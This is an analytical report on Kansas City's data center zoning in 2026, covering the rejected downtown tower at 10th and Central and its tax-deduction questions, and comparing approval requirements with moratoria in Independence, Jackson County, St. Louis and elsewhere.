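Federal tax law may explain this. An owner who gives up the right to redevelop a historic building can deduct the value of that right as a charitable gift. KCUR's *Kansas City residents question whether a 20-story data center...* describes a video in which Austin told investors how the fund calculates the deduction. The fund hires architects and engineers to design a profitable project for the site, and an appraiser values the project as if the fund were going to build it. The fund then subtracts the construction costs and the purchase price, and treats the remaining "lost profit" as roughly the amount its investors can deduct. A more valuable design therefore produces a larger deduction,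 even if nobody builds it.

The fund's investor materials cap the deduction at $2.49 for each dollar invested, according to Sorrell. Investors who put in $10 million and deducted the maximum of $24.9 million would save about $9.2 million in taxes at the top federal income tax rate of 37%. They would recover most of their investment and still own a share of a profitable building.

Nancy McLaughlin, a law professor at the University of Utah who reviewed the documents for Sorrell, thought the fund appeared to be seeking the city's approval as evidence for an inflated valuation. Sorrell's article is openly hostile to the fund and does not establish what was in the appraisal. Austin told KCUR that the tax deduction and the city's review "aren't connected". But he had also told residents that to claim the deduction, the fund had to design the project "as if for construction", so the two processes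 needed much of the same work.

The fund had until 15 October to claim the deduction, which would have ruled out the tower. The proposal still went to the council four weeks later. The fund may have passed up the deduction because it hoped to build, or it may have wanted the vote for another reason. Approval in November would have come too late for an appraisal due in October, though it might have helped in a later dispute with the tax authorities. Tax returns are confidential, so the public does not know whether the fund claimed the deduction.

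### The hearing and the votes

More than 80 people attended the fund's public meeting on 20 July. Peter Carnesciali, the neighborhood association's president, told Axios he did not hear "a single person in favor of the development". A week later, council members Crispin Rea and Eric Bunch announced they opposed the project. Mayor Quinton Lucas was more guarded before the hearing, saying he was "always interested in welcoming new businesses to town", according to Flatland's *Nick's Picks*.

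The City Plan Commission heard the case and rejected the application on Wednesday 5 August, according to Ledonne and Bradley (2026) in *KCMO City Plan Commission votes to deny application*. The vote was 6–0. KCUR reported that 55 people spoke during nearly two hours of testimony. The commission had received 475 letters against the tower and none in support.

Some neighborhood residents, however, had told the television station KCTV5 that a downtown site might make more sense than less-developed land, according to ConstructConnect's *A 20-Story Data Center Proposal Draws Scrutiny in KC, Missouri* (2026).

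Chris Miller, a partner in the fund, asked the commission to postpone its decision so that the fund could order an independent impact study for the city and the public to review. Miller said many of the opponents' opinions were "not founded in fact", but KCUR's account includes no specific errors he identified. The commissioners refused the delay because they thought the project's merits were already clear.

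Commissioner Matt Hasek said the tower was "not a productive use of downtown space" and that the existing three-story building had almost twice the tower's "productive capacity". KCUR does not explain the comparison, but Hasek was presumably thinking of how many people could work in each building, since the tower would have had several times the floor space. Commissioner Tyler Enders said the project did not make sense "in this moment". KCUR's report does not mention what the city's planning staff recommended.

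A study could have helped settle the disputes about water, noise and air pollution, but not whether the city should lose a historic building or use a downtown site for a project without housing. The commission therefore had reasons to vote that did not depend on the missing data. But its refusal meant the public never got an independent check of the fund's figures or of its opponents' claims.

After the hearing, Austin said the fund was disappointed but respected the decision and was considering its next steps. The fund could still ask the council to override the commission. Lucas called a reversal "highly unlikely" and said he would not support it.

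The council took up the proposal in November. Rea, who was preparing to run for mayor, wrote that he would vote no, according to *Council Dudes Restate Opposition Against Downtown KC Data Center* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). He said he would instead support preserving the building and providing affordable housing. His statement and the one he issued with Bunch in July are council members' clearest explanations for opposing the tower.

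### Objections to this tower and to data centers in general

The opposition included objections both to this building on this site and to data centers anywhere. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an objection would also apply to an apartment tower of the same size at 10th and Central.

| Objection | Who raised it | Would it apply to an apartment tower? |
|---|---|---|
| Demolition of the 1900 building | Historic Kansas City, Rea and Bunch | Yes |
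| A tower unsuited to the site | Downtown Neighborhood Association | Yes |
| Doubts about the developer's intentions | Downtown Neighborhood Association, Rea and Bunch | Yes |
| Few jobs and no residents | Rea and Bunch | No |
| Heavy use of energy and water | KC Data Center Watchdog | Mostly not |
| Noise | Residents | Mostly not |
| More heat in the surrounding streets | Residents | Partly |

One strong objection concerned preservation. Ethan Starr, the director of the nonprofit Historic Kansas City, told the commission that the fund had presented its purchase as an investment in preservation and then asked to demolish the building. This criticism was hard to answer because the fund had signed a deed promising to preserve the building.

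The tower's scale was a weaker ground for refusal. Another site at the same intersection was in the DC-15 district early in 2026, according to UMKC. That district has no height limit and allows floor space of up to 15 times the lot's area. If 934 Central was also in that district, the tower complied, with floor space about 14 times the area of its lot. SOM may well have designed it to fit the limit. Neighbors could still argue that 384 feet was too tall for the block, but the height alone would not have violated the code.

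Rea and Bunch said in July that the tower would "add few employees and zero residents" and would not contribute to downtown's growth. Hasek made a similar complaint about productive use. These objections to the project's value to the city apply to almost any data center, because data centers have no residents and few of them employ many people. If the city treats these objections as enough reason to refuse a permit, it will be hard to open any new data center downtown.

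SOM designed the tower so that a later owner could convert it to homes or offices if demand for computing fell. That might have reassured people who worried about the building ending up empty, but it would not have brought residents downtown while it housed computers.

The fund told KCTV5 that concerns about noise and environmental effects were premature and that the tower's equipment would be no louder than that of other high-rises. Most tall buildings have backup generators, but they do not generate 30 megawatts of their own power or cool that many servers. The fund might have been right about the noise, but a study before the hearing would have been a better way to show it.

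### What the January rules contributed

According to Sorrell, the tower needed a special use permit because the January change made data centers a special use downtown. Axios also reported that the tower could go ahead with such a permit, which matches the city's use table for the downtown core and mixed-use districts.

However, such permits normally go to the Board of Zoning Adjustment, not the council. Crow describes the August hearing as a review of the development plan, and Austin told residents that two city boards would have to approve the project. The tower most likely needed approval for both the permit and the plan, and failed at the plan stage. If the council was also voting on the permit, the city does not always follow its usual procedure for data centers.

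ConstructConnect describes the project as primarily a "communications service establishment, or data center". The first term is the old category, which the fund may have used out of habit. The wording probably made no legal difference. The fund applied about five months after the ordinance passed and said it was doing its research under the new zoning rules.

The fund could not have built the tower by right under the old code either. The tower was three and a half times the size at which the 2024 standards required an approved development plan. The fund would therefore still have faced a review, and probably a public hearing and a council vote.

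But it would have been in a stronger position in that review. The old standards allowed data centers downtown if the city approved their plans, so the city would have had to find fault with the plan. The tower's height was probably legal. Demolition might not have justified refusal either, because National Register listing does not by itself prevent a private owner from demolishing a building. Starr said the city's Historic Preservation Commission would have to review new designs for the site, but the commission may not have the power to reject them.

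The city might still have refused the plan because it conflicted with downtown policy, but the fund would have had a better chance of challenging that decision in court. The permit requirement lets officials consider directly whether a data center belongs on the site.

The January rules relaxed the limit on the ground floor, allowing a data center to take up half of it. The tower's design appears to have met the new limit, since its floors averaged about 7,000 square feet and a 4,140-square-foot coffee shop would have filled more than half of a typical floor. Under the old standards, the fund might have had to move any data center equipment on the ground floor to the basement or an upper floor.

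KCUR's account of the project mentions the new noise limits and minimum distances, but these may not have applied to a downtown tower too small to be a Large Format Use. The city could have dealt with noise through conditions on the special use permit, which the old code would not have required for a project this size.

The tower is an unusual test of the ordinance because few applicants will ask to demolish a landmark they have promised to preserve. A company that put servers in an existing office building would avoid the arguments about demolition and height, but the Board of Zoning Adjustment would still have to decide whether a lack of jobs and residents justified refusing a permit.

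## How an approval requirement compares with a moratorium

Kansas City's council chose an approval requirement for data centers on 15 January 2026. The same day, however, it imposed a moratorium, or temporary halt, on approvals until January 2031 for detention facilities that the city does not own or operate, according to the City of Kansas City's *Kansas City Passes Moratorium on Non-Municipal Detention Facilities* (2026).

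| | Kansas City's data center rules | A typical data center moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Application filed tomorrow | The city reviews it | The city does not accept it |
| Duration | Until the council amends the code | Often 100 days to a year, sometimes extended |
| Who must persuade officials | The developer, except on the use itself in manufacturing districts | Whoever wants to extend the halt or end it early |
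| Projects already approved | Mostly unaffected | Usually exempt |
| Likeliest lawsuit | An appeal against one refusal | A claim that officials skipped the required procedure |

### An application filed tomorrow

Kansas City would review a data center application filed in early December 2026. The code already permits data centers in manufacturing districts, but one downtown would need a permit from the Board of Zoning Adjustment.

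In neighboring Independence, a company proposing a new data center would probably have to wait. The city's 180-day moratorium stops it from accepting, processing or issuing permits for new data centers, according to the City of Independence's *City Council Approves Temporary Moratorium*. The council passed it unanimously on 6 July, although opponents of data centers wished it went further (Palmer, 2026, *‘A good start’*). Counted from the vote, the moratorium lasts until 2 January 2027, and the council can extend it.

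When Independence's moratorium ends, a large project will face stricter approval rules there than in much of Kansas City. *Amid moratorium, Independence passes new rules for data center, battery storage zoning* (Palmer, 2026) dates the new requirements to 5 October. The Independence council must now approve any "major" data center, one with an electrical load above five megawatts, according to a KCTV5 report quoted in *Independence Passes Data Center Crackdown* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). A campus the size of Google's Project Mica, which is 500 megawatts or more, would need no special permission for the use in a Kansas City manufacturing district, though the city council there might have to approve its development plan.

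Electrical load reflects residents' main complaints better than floor space does. A small building full of AI servers can use more power than a much larger one with older machines. Floor space is better for judging whether a building will overwhelm the houses next to it.

Another advantage of a moratorium is that developers cannot rush to file while officials write new rules. Kansas City's draft was public for seven months before the vote, and in that time Port KC approved bond financing for Project Mica and Project Kestrel. The timing is not evidence of a rush, because companies plan campuses of that size well in advance, but nothing in the city's process would have prevented one.

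### How long each one lasts

Kansas City's rules remain in force unless the council changes them, whereas a moratorium has an end date, which can be extended. Baltimore County, Maryland, extended its moratorium by a year in September 2026 (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). Lexington, Kentucky, passed one in June 2026 and in October extended it to October 2027 (City of Lexington, *Data Centers in Lexington*). A developer there will have waited about 16 months by the time it ends.

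Missouri's earlier moratoriums were shorter. *Missouri Moratoria* (mjbommar, 2026), an online list, includes a 100-day moratorium that Peculiar adopted in August 2024 and let expire. St. Charles adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 and had replaced it by April 2026.

The time a moratorium provides is most useful to a government that has no rules to apply. New Orleans had no clear definition of a data center in its zoning law in January 2026, when residents opposed one proposed for the New Orleans East area. Council President JP Morrell said that "to ban data centers, you have to define them", according to Axios' *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban* (2026). Madison, Wisconsin, passed a moratorium around that time, according to Smart Cities Dive. Kansas City had less need for one by then because its planners had already written a definition.

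Kansas City's council ordered its study of energy and water only after the vote. A halt that lasted until the study was finished would have given developers a reason to press for it. Without a halt, the study can be delayed while projects go ahead. Independence did impose a halt, and it passed new zoning rules after 91 days, about half the time it had allowed itself. That is only one case, and Independence could use Kansas City's ordinance as a model, but it is evidence against the objection that a halt only postpones decisions.

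### Jackson County's halt does not cover Kansas City

The Jackson County Legislature voted 8–0 for its own 180-day moratorium on 22 June 2026, according to Ingram's. County staff were to review the existing rules and recommend new ones. Much of Kansas City is in Jackson County, and KCUR mentioned the moratorium in August while describing the fight over data centers in Kansas City, so a reader could easily think it applied there.

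Jackson County's moratorium almost certainly does not apply inside Kansas City, because Missouri counties zone the land outside city limits and cities zone the land inside them. Government Technology's *County Near Kansas City Considers Data Center Zoning Change*, a reprinted *Kansas City Star* article, described the original proposal as aimed at unincorporated areas. Knute's *Jackson County legislator introduces 120-day moratorium* described it the same way, but also said it would effectively halt all future applications in the county. Even a countywide halt would miss the hyperscale campuses in the Northland, which is in Clay and Platte counties.

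The halt ends on 19 December, counting from the vote. Higginbotham still described it as a 180-day pause on 20 November, so the county had probably not extended it by then. *Jackson County legislators push to establish new data center guardrails* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that legislators were still pushing for new rules in early October. If they do not finish before the halt ends, applications can resume under the rules that the halt was supposed to replace.

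### Who has to persuade officials

When a data center is permitted by right, its opponents have to find something wrong with the plans. In Edgerton, Kansas, on the southwestern edge of the metropolitan area, for example, the Dubai-based company DAMAC Digital wanted to convert a warehouse of nearly 400,000 square feet into an $860 million data center. Before the planning commission voted in June 2026, the city attorney reminded members that they had to base any refusal on the existing code and that refusing a project that complied would invite a lawsuit, according to the Johnson County Post's *Edgerton denies Logistics Park data center proposal, as city weighs broader moratorium* (2026).

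Commissioner Adam Draskovich found a rule requiring fuel tanks to be underground, and DAMAC's plans did not show underground tanks for its diesel generators. He also argued that the plan did not follow good principles of land planning and site design. After a short recess, the company agreed to change its plans, but a motion to refuse was already before the commission, which passed it 3–2. One resident called the result "a short-term victory", which seems right because DAMAC can return with plans that comply with the rule by burying the tanks.

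In downtown Kansas City, a developer seeking a special use permit must show that the project suits the site, and opponents do not have to find a technical violation. Neighbors of a manufacturing district are in a position closer to that of Edgerton's residents, because the code already permits data centers there.

During a moratorium, no developer can win approval, however good the project. But a moratorium ends automatically, so its supporters have to win another vote to extend it. An approval requirement stays in force unless its opponents win a vote to repeal it.

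### Projects already approved

Neither tool has stopped a large project that was already under way in the Kansas City area. The January rules did not affect Meta's campus. Independence exempted projects it had approved and applications it had already received, and it named the Dutch company Nebius's data center as one of them. Nebius had broken ground on its 400-acre site in May.

The exemption also seems to cover a second project, which the developer Patmos has proposed on Little Blue Parkway. *Independence neighbors share data center frustration as city delays decision* (Ledonne, 2026) reports that the Independence council postponed a vote on a lease for the project from 16 November to December. Residents who heard that the city had halted data centers could reasonably have been surprised to find one on the agenda four months later.

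A moratorium can be stricter than an approval requirement. Kansas City's moratorium on detention facilities covers pending applications as well as future ones, and the council could have done the same for data centers. A company that has only applied usually has a weaker legal claim than one that has started building, so a moratorium on pending applications is easier to defend than one that stops construction.

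### Challenges in court

The US Supreme Court considered temporary building halts in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all construction on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. Landowners argued that the government had temporarily taken all the value of their land and so automatically owed them compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

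The Court disagreed, 6–3, holding that a temporary halt is not automatically a taking and that judges should weigh the circumstances, including the cost to the owner, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the character of the government's action. It set no time limit but suggested that a moratorium of more than a year deserves "special skepticism". It also recognized that without a halt, owners would have reason to build before the new plan took effect.

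A data center halt is much easier to defend than the one at Lake Tahoe because it blocks only one use of the land. An owner in Jackson County can still farm the land or apply to build a warehouse. Missouri's constitution also requires compensation when the government damages private property for public use, but an owner who lost one profitable use for six months would have a weak claim under either constitution. Lexington's 16-month halt exceeds the length at which the Court advised more suspicion, though it too leaves owners with other uses.

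Procedure may be the greater risk for a moratorium in Missouri. The state's zoning statute requires a public hearing, with at least 15 days' notice, before a city's zoning regulation takes effect. A developer could argue that a moratorium on permits is a zoning regulation and so requires that hearing. Independence imposed its moratorium by resolution, according to Palmer, so a developer there might also argue that a resolution cannot suspend an ordinance. Kansas City's data center rules are less vulnerable to such challenges because they went through months of hearings.

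Officials in Nodaway County, in northwest Missouri, heard similar advice in May. Sheridan Express (2026) reports that a speaker considered a moratorium most defensible if it lasted six to 12 months and the county used that time to gather information and learn what it could legally do. The speaker thought it much worse to declare a moratorium and hope the problem would go away. The county took no action that day. Missouri counties have narrower powers than a large city with its own charter, and the same report questioned whether Camden County's data center ordinance, which lets the county issue and revoke permits, would survive in court.

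A challenge to Kansas City's rules would more likely concern a single decision. If the Board of Zoning Adjustment refuses a permit, the developer can go to the circuit court, which checks whether the board followed the law and had substantial evidence. A refusal based only on the number of opposition letters would be vulnerable. If the council refuses a rezoning, the developer has a harder case, because Missouri courts treat rezoning as a legislative choice and generally accept the council's decision if reasonable people could disagree about it. The city's legal position is therefore strongest where the code prohibits data centers and weakest in manufacturing districts, where a refusal would need a basis in the written standards or the development plan.

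### The Armory approval in St. Louis

St. Louis considered both an approval requirement and a moratorium in the same week. Mayor Cara Spencer ordered city departments in September 2025 to write a framework for regulating data centers. Staff presented their draft on 11 February 2026 at a hearing that more than 120 people attended in person or online, according to the City of St. Louis' *Proposed Data Center Regulations*. Two days later, the Board of Aldermen voted down a bill for a one-year moratorium on data center permits. In April, city officials unanimously approved a data center at the Armory, an old warehouse, according to Spencer Fane's *St. Louis Develops Data Center Zoning Rules Amid AI-Driven Buildout* (2026).

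The approval came with many conditions, including ones on water use, noise and sustainability. The developer also had to sign a community benefits agreement, a binding contract with the city that requires it to build and maintain the surrounding roads and sidewalks and bars it from seeking local tax abatements. The developer must also pay significant damages if the data center brings in less tax revenue than projected. The projection for the first year is $27.4 million for the city and $33.4 million for its public schools.

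Spencer Fane, a law firm with a real estate development practice, calls the decision a win for the industry. But the damages clause makes the forecast more believable than most, because the developer loses money if the forecast is wrong. Kansas City's incentives for Golden Plains were nearly the opposite, since the city gave up most of the property tax in the hope of investment.

The Armory project in St. Louis shows that a city can review a data center, attach demanding conditions and still have a developer who wants to build. The city approved it through a conditional use permit, its equivalent of a special use permit. The case does not show how St. Louis's new rules work, because they were not yet law; the planning commission did not recommend them to the aldermen until June. Kansas City's zoning board could probably impose the Armory's conditions on noise and perhaps those on water. It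 would have more trouble requiring payments for missed tax forecasts, because its conditions must relate to the project's impact. The council would probably have to negotiate those payments in a separate agreement.

### The best case for each

Supporters of review can point to the Armory. Unless officials write in a size limit, a moratorium treats a few racks of servers in an office building much like a campus that needs its own substation. Review lets the city refuse bad projects and improve the others. It also avoids stopping work for people who had no part in the dispute. Ralph Oropeza of the Greater Kansas City Building and Construction Trades Council told Higginbotham that his council "will oppose any moratorium" because pauses lead to lost apprenticeships. Chuck Caisley, Evergy's chief customer officer, said temporary bans "aren't the best tool" and that communities should ask developers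 for benefits such as school funding. Neither is neutral, since Evergy would sell the power and the unions would do the building, but losing apprenticeships would be a real harm.

Supporters of review can also argue that other rules already deal with part of the problem. Higginbotham reports that regulators in Missouri and Kansas require data centers served by Evergy to sign up for at least 12 years and pay for at least 80% of the power they reserve. If this tariff protects household bills directly, a halt on construction is a blunt way to do the same, though waiting would still be sensible if nobody yet knew whether the tariff worked.

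One argument for a moratorium is that reviewing each proposal puts a burden on residents. In Kansas City, 55 people testified and hundreds wrote letters to stop one downtown tower, and they would have to do it again for a new proposal. Brooke Bowlin of Sunrise Movement KC told KCUR that without a full ban, "developers will continue to propose them". Residents made a similar complaint in Columbus, Ohio, where over a dozen told council members in July that proposed regulations did not go far enough. Many wanted a moratorium, according to WYSU's *Columbus City Council to pursue data center regulations instead of ban* (2026).

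Timing is another argument for a moratorium. Sean Smith, who proposed Jackson County's moratorium, told Ingram's in *Data Overload* that it would let the county think "when we don't have an application pending". Once a company has applied, any new rule looks like an attack on that company or a favor to it. Smith also wanted developers to know what was acceptable before they applied, which could benefit them too.

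The approval requirement already gives Kansas City strong control over data centers downtown, as the rejected tower showed. It gives the city much less control in manufacturing districts, where developers are most likely to want a campus. A moratorium on large data centers would block such projects while the council decided whether to require a permit there too. If the council then changed nothing, the moratorium would only have delayed them.

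### Would developers go elsewhere?

The architect Justin Murray warned the council in January that tighter rules could send data centers, and their jobs and taxes, elsewhere. This is plausible, because a company that needs cheap land and a lot of power can usually choose among several cities, and a hearing that could end in refusal adds risk. The available evidence does not support a large effect, though it cannot rule out a small one.

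Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, ended by-right approval in March 2025. New projects there now need a public hearing and the approval of the county board. So far, the change is a poor test of how an approval requirement affects construction. The county had already approved enough data centers to keep builders busy for years, so continued construction is little evidence of the new rule's effect. Developers had also been spreading into other Virginia counties long before the vote, as land in Loudoun grew expensive and new power connections became slow. If more of them leave now, it will be hard to separate the effect of the hearing from that of land prices.

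The evidence from Missouri is more recent, and it is mixed:

- Evergy still had more than 200 applications from data centers seeking power across Kansas and Missouri in November, according to Higginbotham. Demand in the region has clearly survived the new rules. However, the figure does not show how many of the applicants want to be in Kansas City, and developers sometimes request power at several sites for one project.
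- The developer of the Armory accepted strict conditions in St. Louis and gave up local tax abatements.
- Nebius, which already had a data center in downtown Kansas City, is building its far larger one in Independence. This looks like what Murray predicted. But Independence approved the tax breaks only about two months after Kansas City's vote, and a company does not plan a $150 billion project in two months. The tax breaks, worth about $6 billion, are a more obvious attraction than the zoning.

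Developers also have fewer places to go than they did in January. Independence and Jackson County have imposed halts, and in June the Edgerton council was considering a six-month pause. Cindy Holscher, the governor-elect of Kansas, supports a temporary ban there, according to Higginbotham. When more governments restrict data centers at the same time, a project has to move farther to avoid the restrictions, and a company that must be close to its users in Kansas City cannot move far.

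Murray's argument probably applies more to a halt than to Kansas City's rules, which still permit data centers in manufacturing districts. The effect of a halt would also depend on its length. Google says its data centers usually take 18 to 24 months to build, so a 180-day wait would add a quarter to a third to that time. That is a significant delay, but some campuses will wait years for their full power supply anyway. A halt that officials keep extending would be much more likely to drive companies away than a single 180-day one.

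The loss would also be smaller than Murray suggested if the city would otherwise have waived much of the tax. Port KC's withdrawal from data center projects may matter more than the zoning. Its chief executive, Jon Stephens, told Higginbotham that the agency was not "currently considering any data center projects". A developer who has been counting on a 75% property tax exemption could be more likely to leave over that than over a public hearing.

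### The campaign for a citywide ban

Sunrise Movement KC and KC Data Center Watchdog have called for a total ban on new data centers in Kansas City since August 2026, and by November they were considering a public vote as a fallback. A *Kansas City Star* column quoted by Tony's Kansas City said city officials were "weighing their options". The column also says Watchdog draws its members from existing activist groups, including KC Tenants and Missouri Workers Power.

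Mayor Quinton Lucas has moved toward the campaigners' position but has not adopted it. In December 2025 he said the city might well get more hyperscale campuses. By 20 November 2026 he wanted to pause all new large data centers so that the city could do "a good deal more research and community engagement", he told Higginbotham. A pause would let the council allow large data centers again later, and it would presumably not cover the small ones, which campaigners also want to ban. The council's unanimous vote against the downtown tower does not show how many members would support a pause or a ban.

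In 2026, Missouri Workers Power gathered signatures for a ballot question about public money for a downtown baseball stadium. The city council let its deadline to act pass, so the group asked the city clerk for an election. The city charter then requires the council to put the question on the next available ballot, which is in April 2027, according to KSHB 41's *Group submits request for citywide vote in April*. The deadline for November's ballot was ten weeks before the election. If the same interval applies in April, supporters of a data center ban would have to complete every step of this process by late January to get on that ballot.

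A petition to ban data centers could also face a legal obstacle that the stadium petition does not. Because a ban is a zoning rule, opponents could argue that voters cannot adopt it by petition without the public hearing that state law requires. In Independence, residents collected about 5,000 signatures to put the Nebius tax breaks to a vote, but a judge ruled in March that the city was right to refuse, according to KCUR's *Judge says Independence residents can't force vote on data center tax breaks* (2026). That ruling concerned tax incentives, so it does not settle whether voters could ban a land use. Independence voters also responded by removing three of the five council members who approved the tax breaks.

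Kansas campaigners had more success in court. In Ottawa, a judge ordered that the 3 November ballot include a proposed ban on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, according to O'Shea Becker (2026). KSHB 41's *Can Kansas voters block data centers?* reported that El Dorado's city commissioners added a proposed ban on "high-impact data centers" to that month's ballot after a judge classified the petition as legislative. The classification matters because Kansas voters can use petitions to make laws but not administrative decisions. Missouri courts would apply their own state's law, so these rulings offer Kansas City's campaigners more encouragement than legal support.

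On 12 November, the day Kansas City's council rejected the tower, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a nationwide moratorium, according to Keegan. Murray's objection would not apply within the United States under a national moratorium, because a developer could not avoid it by choosing another American city.
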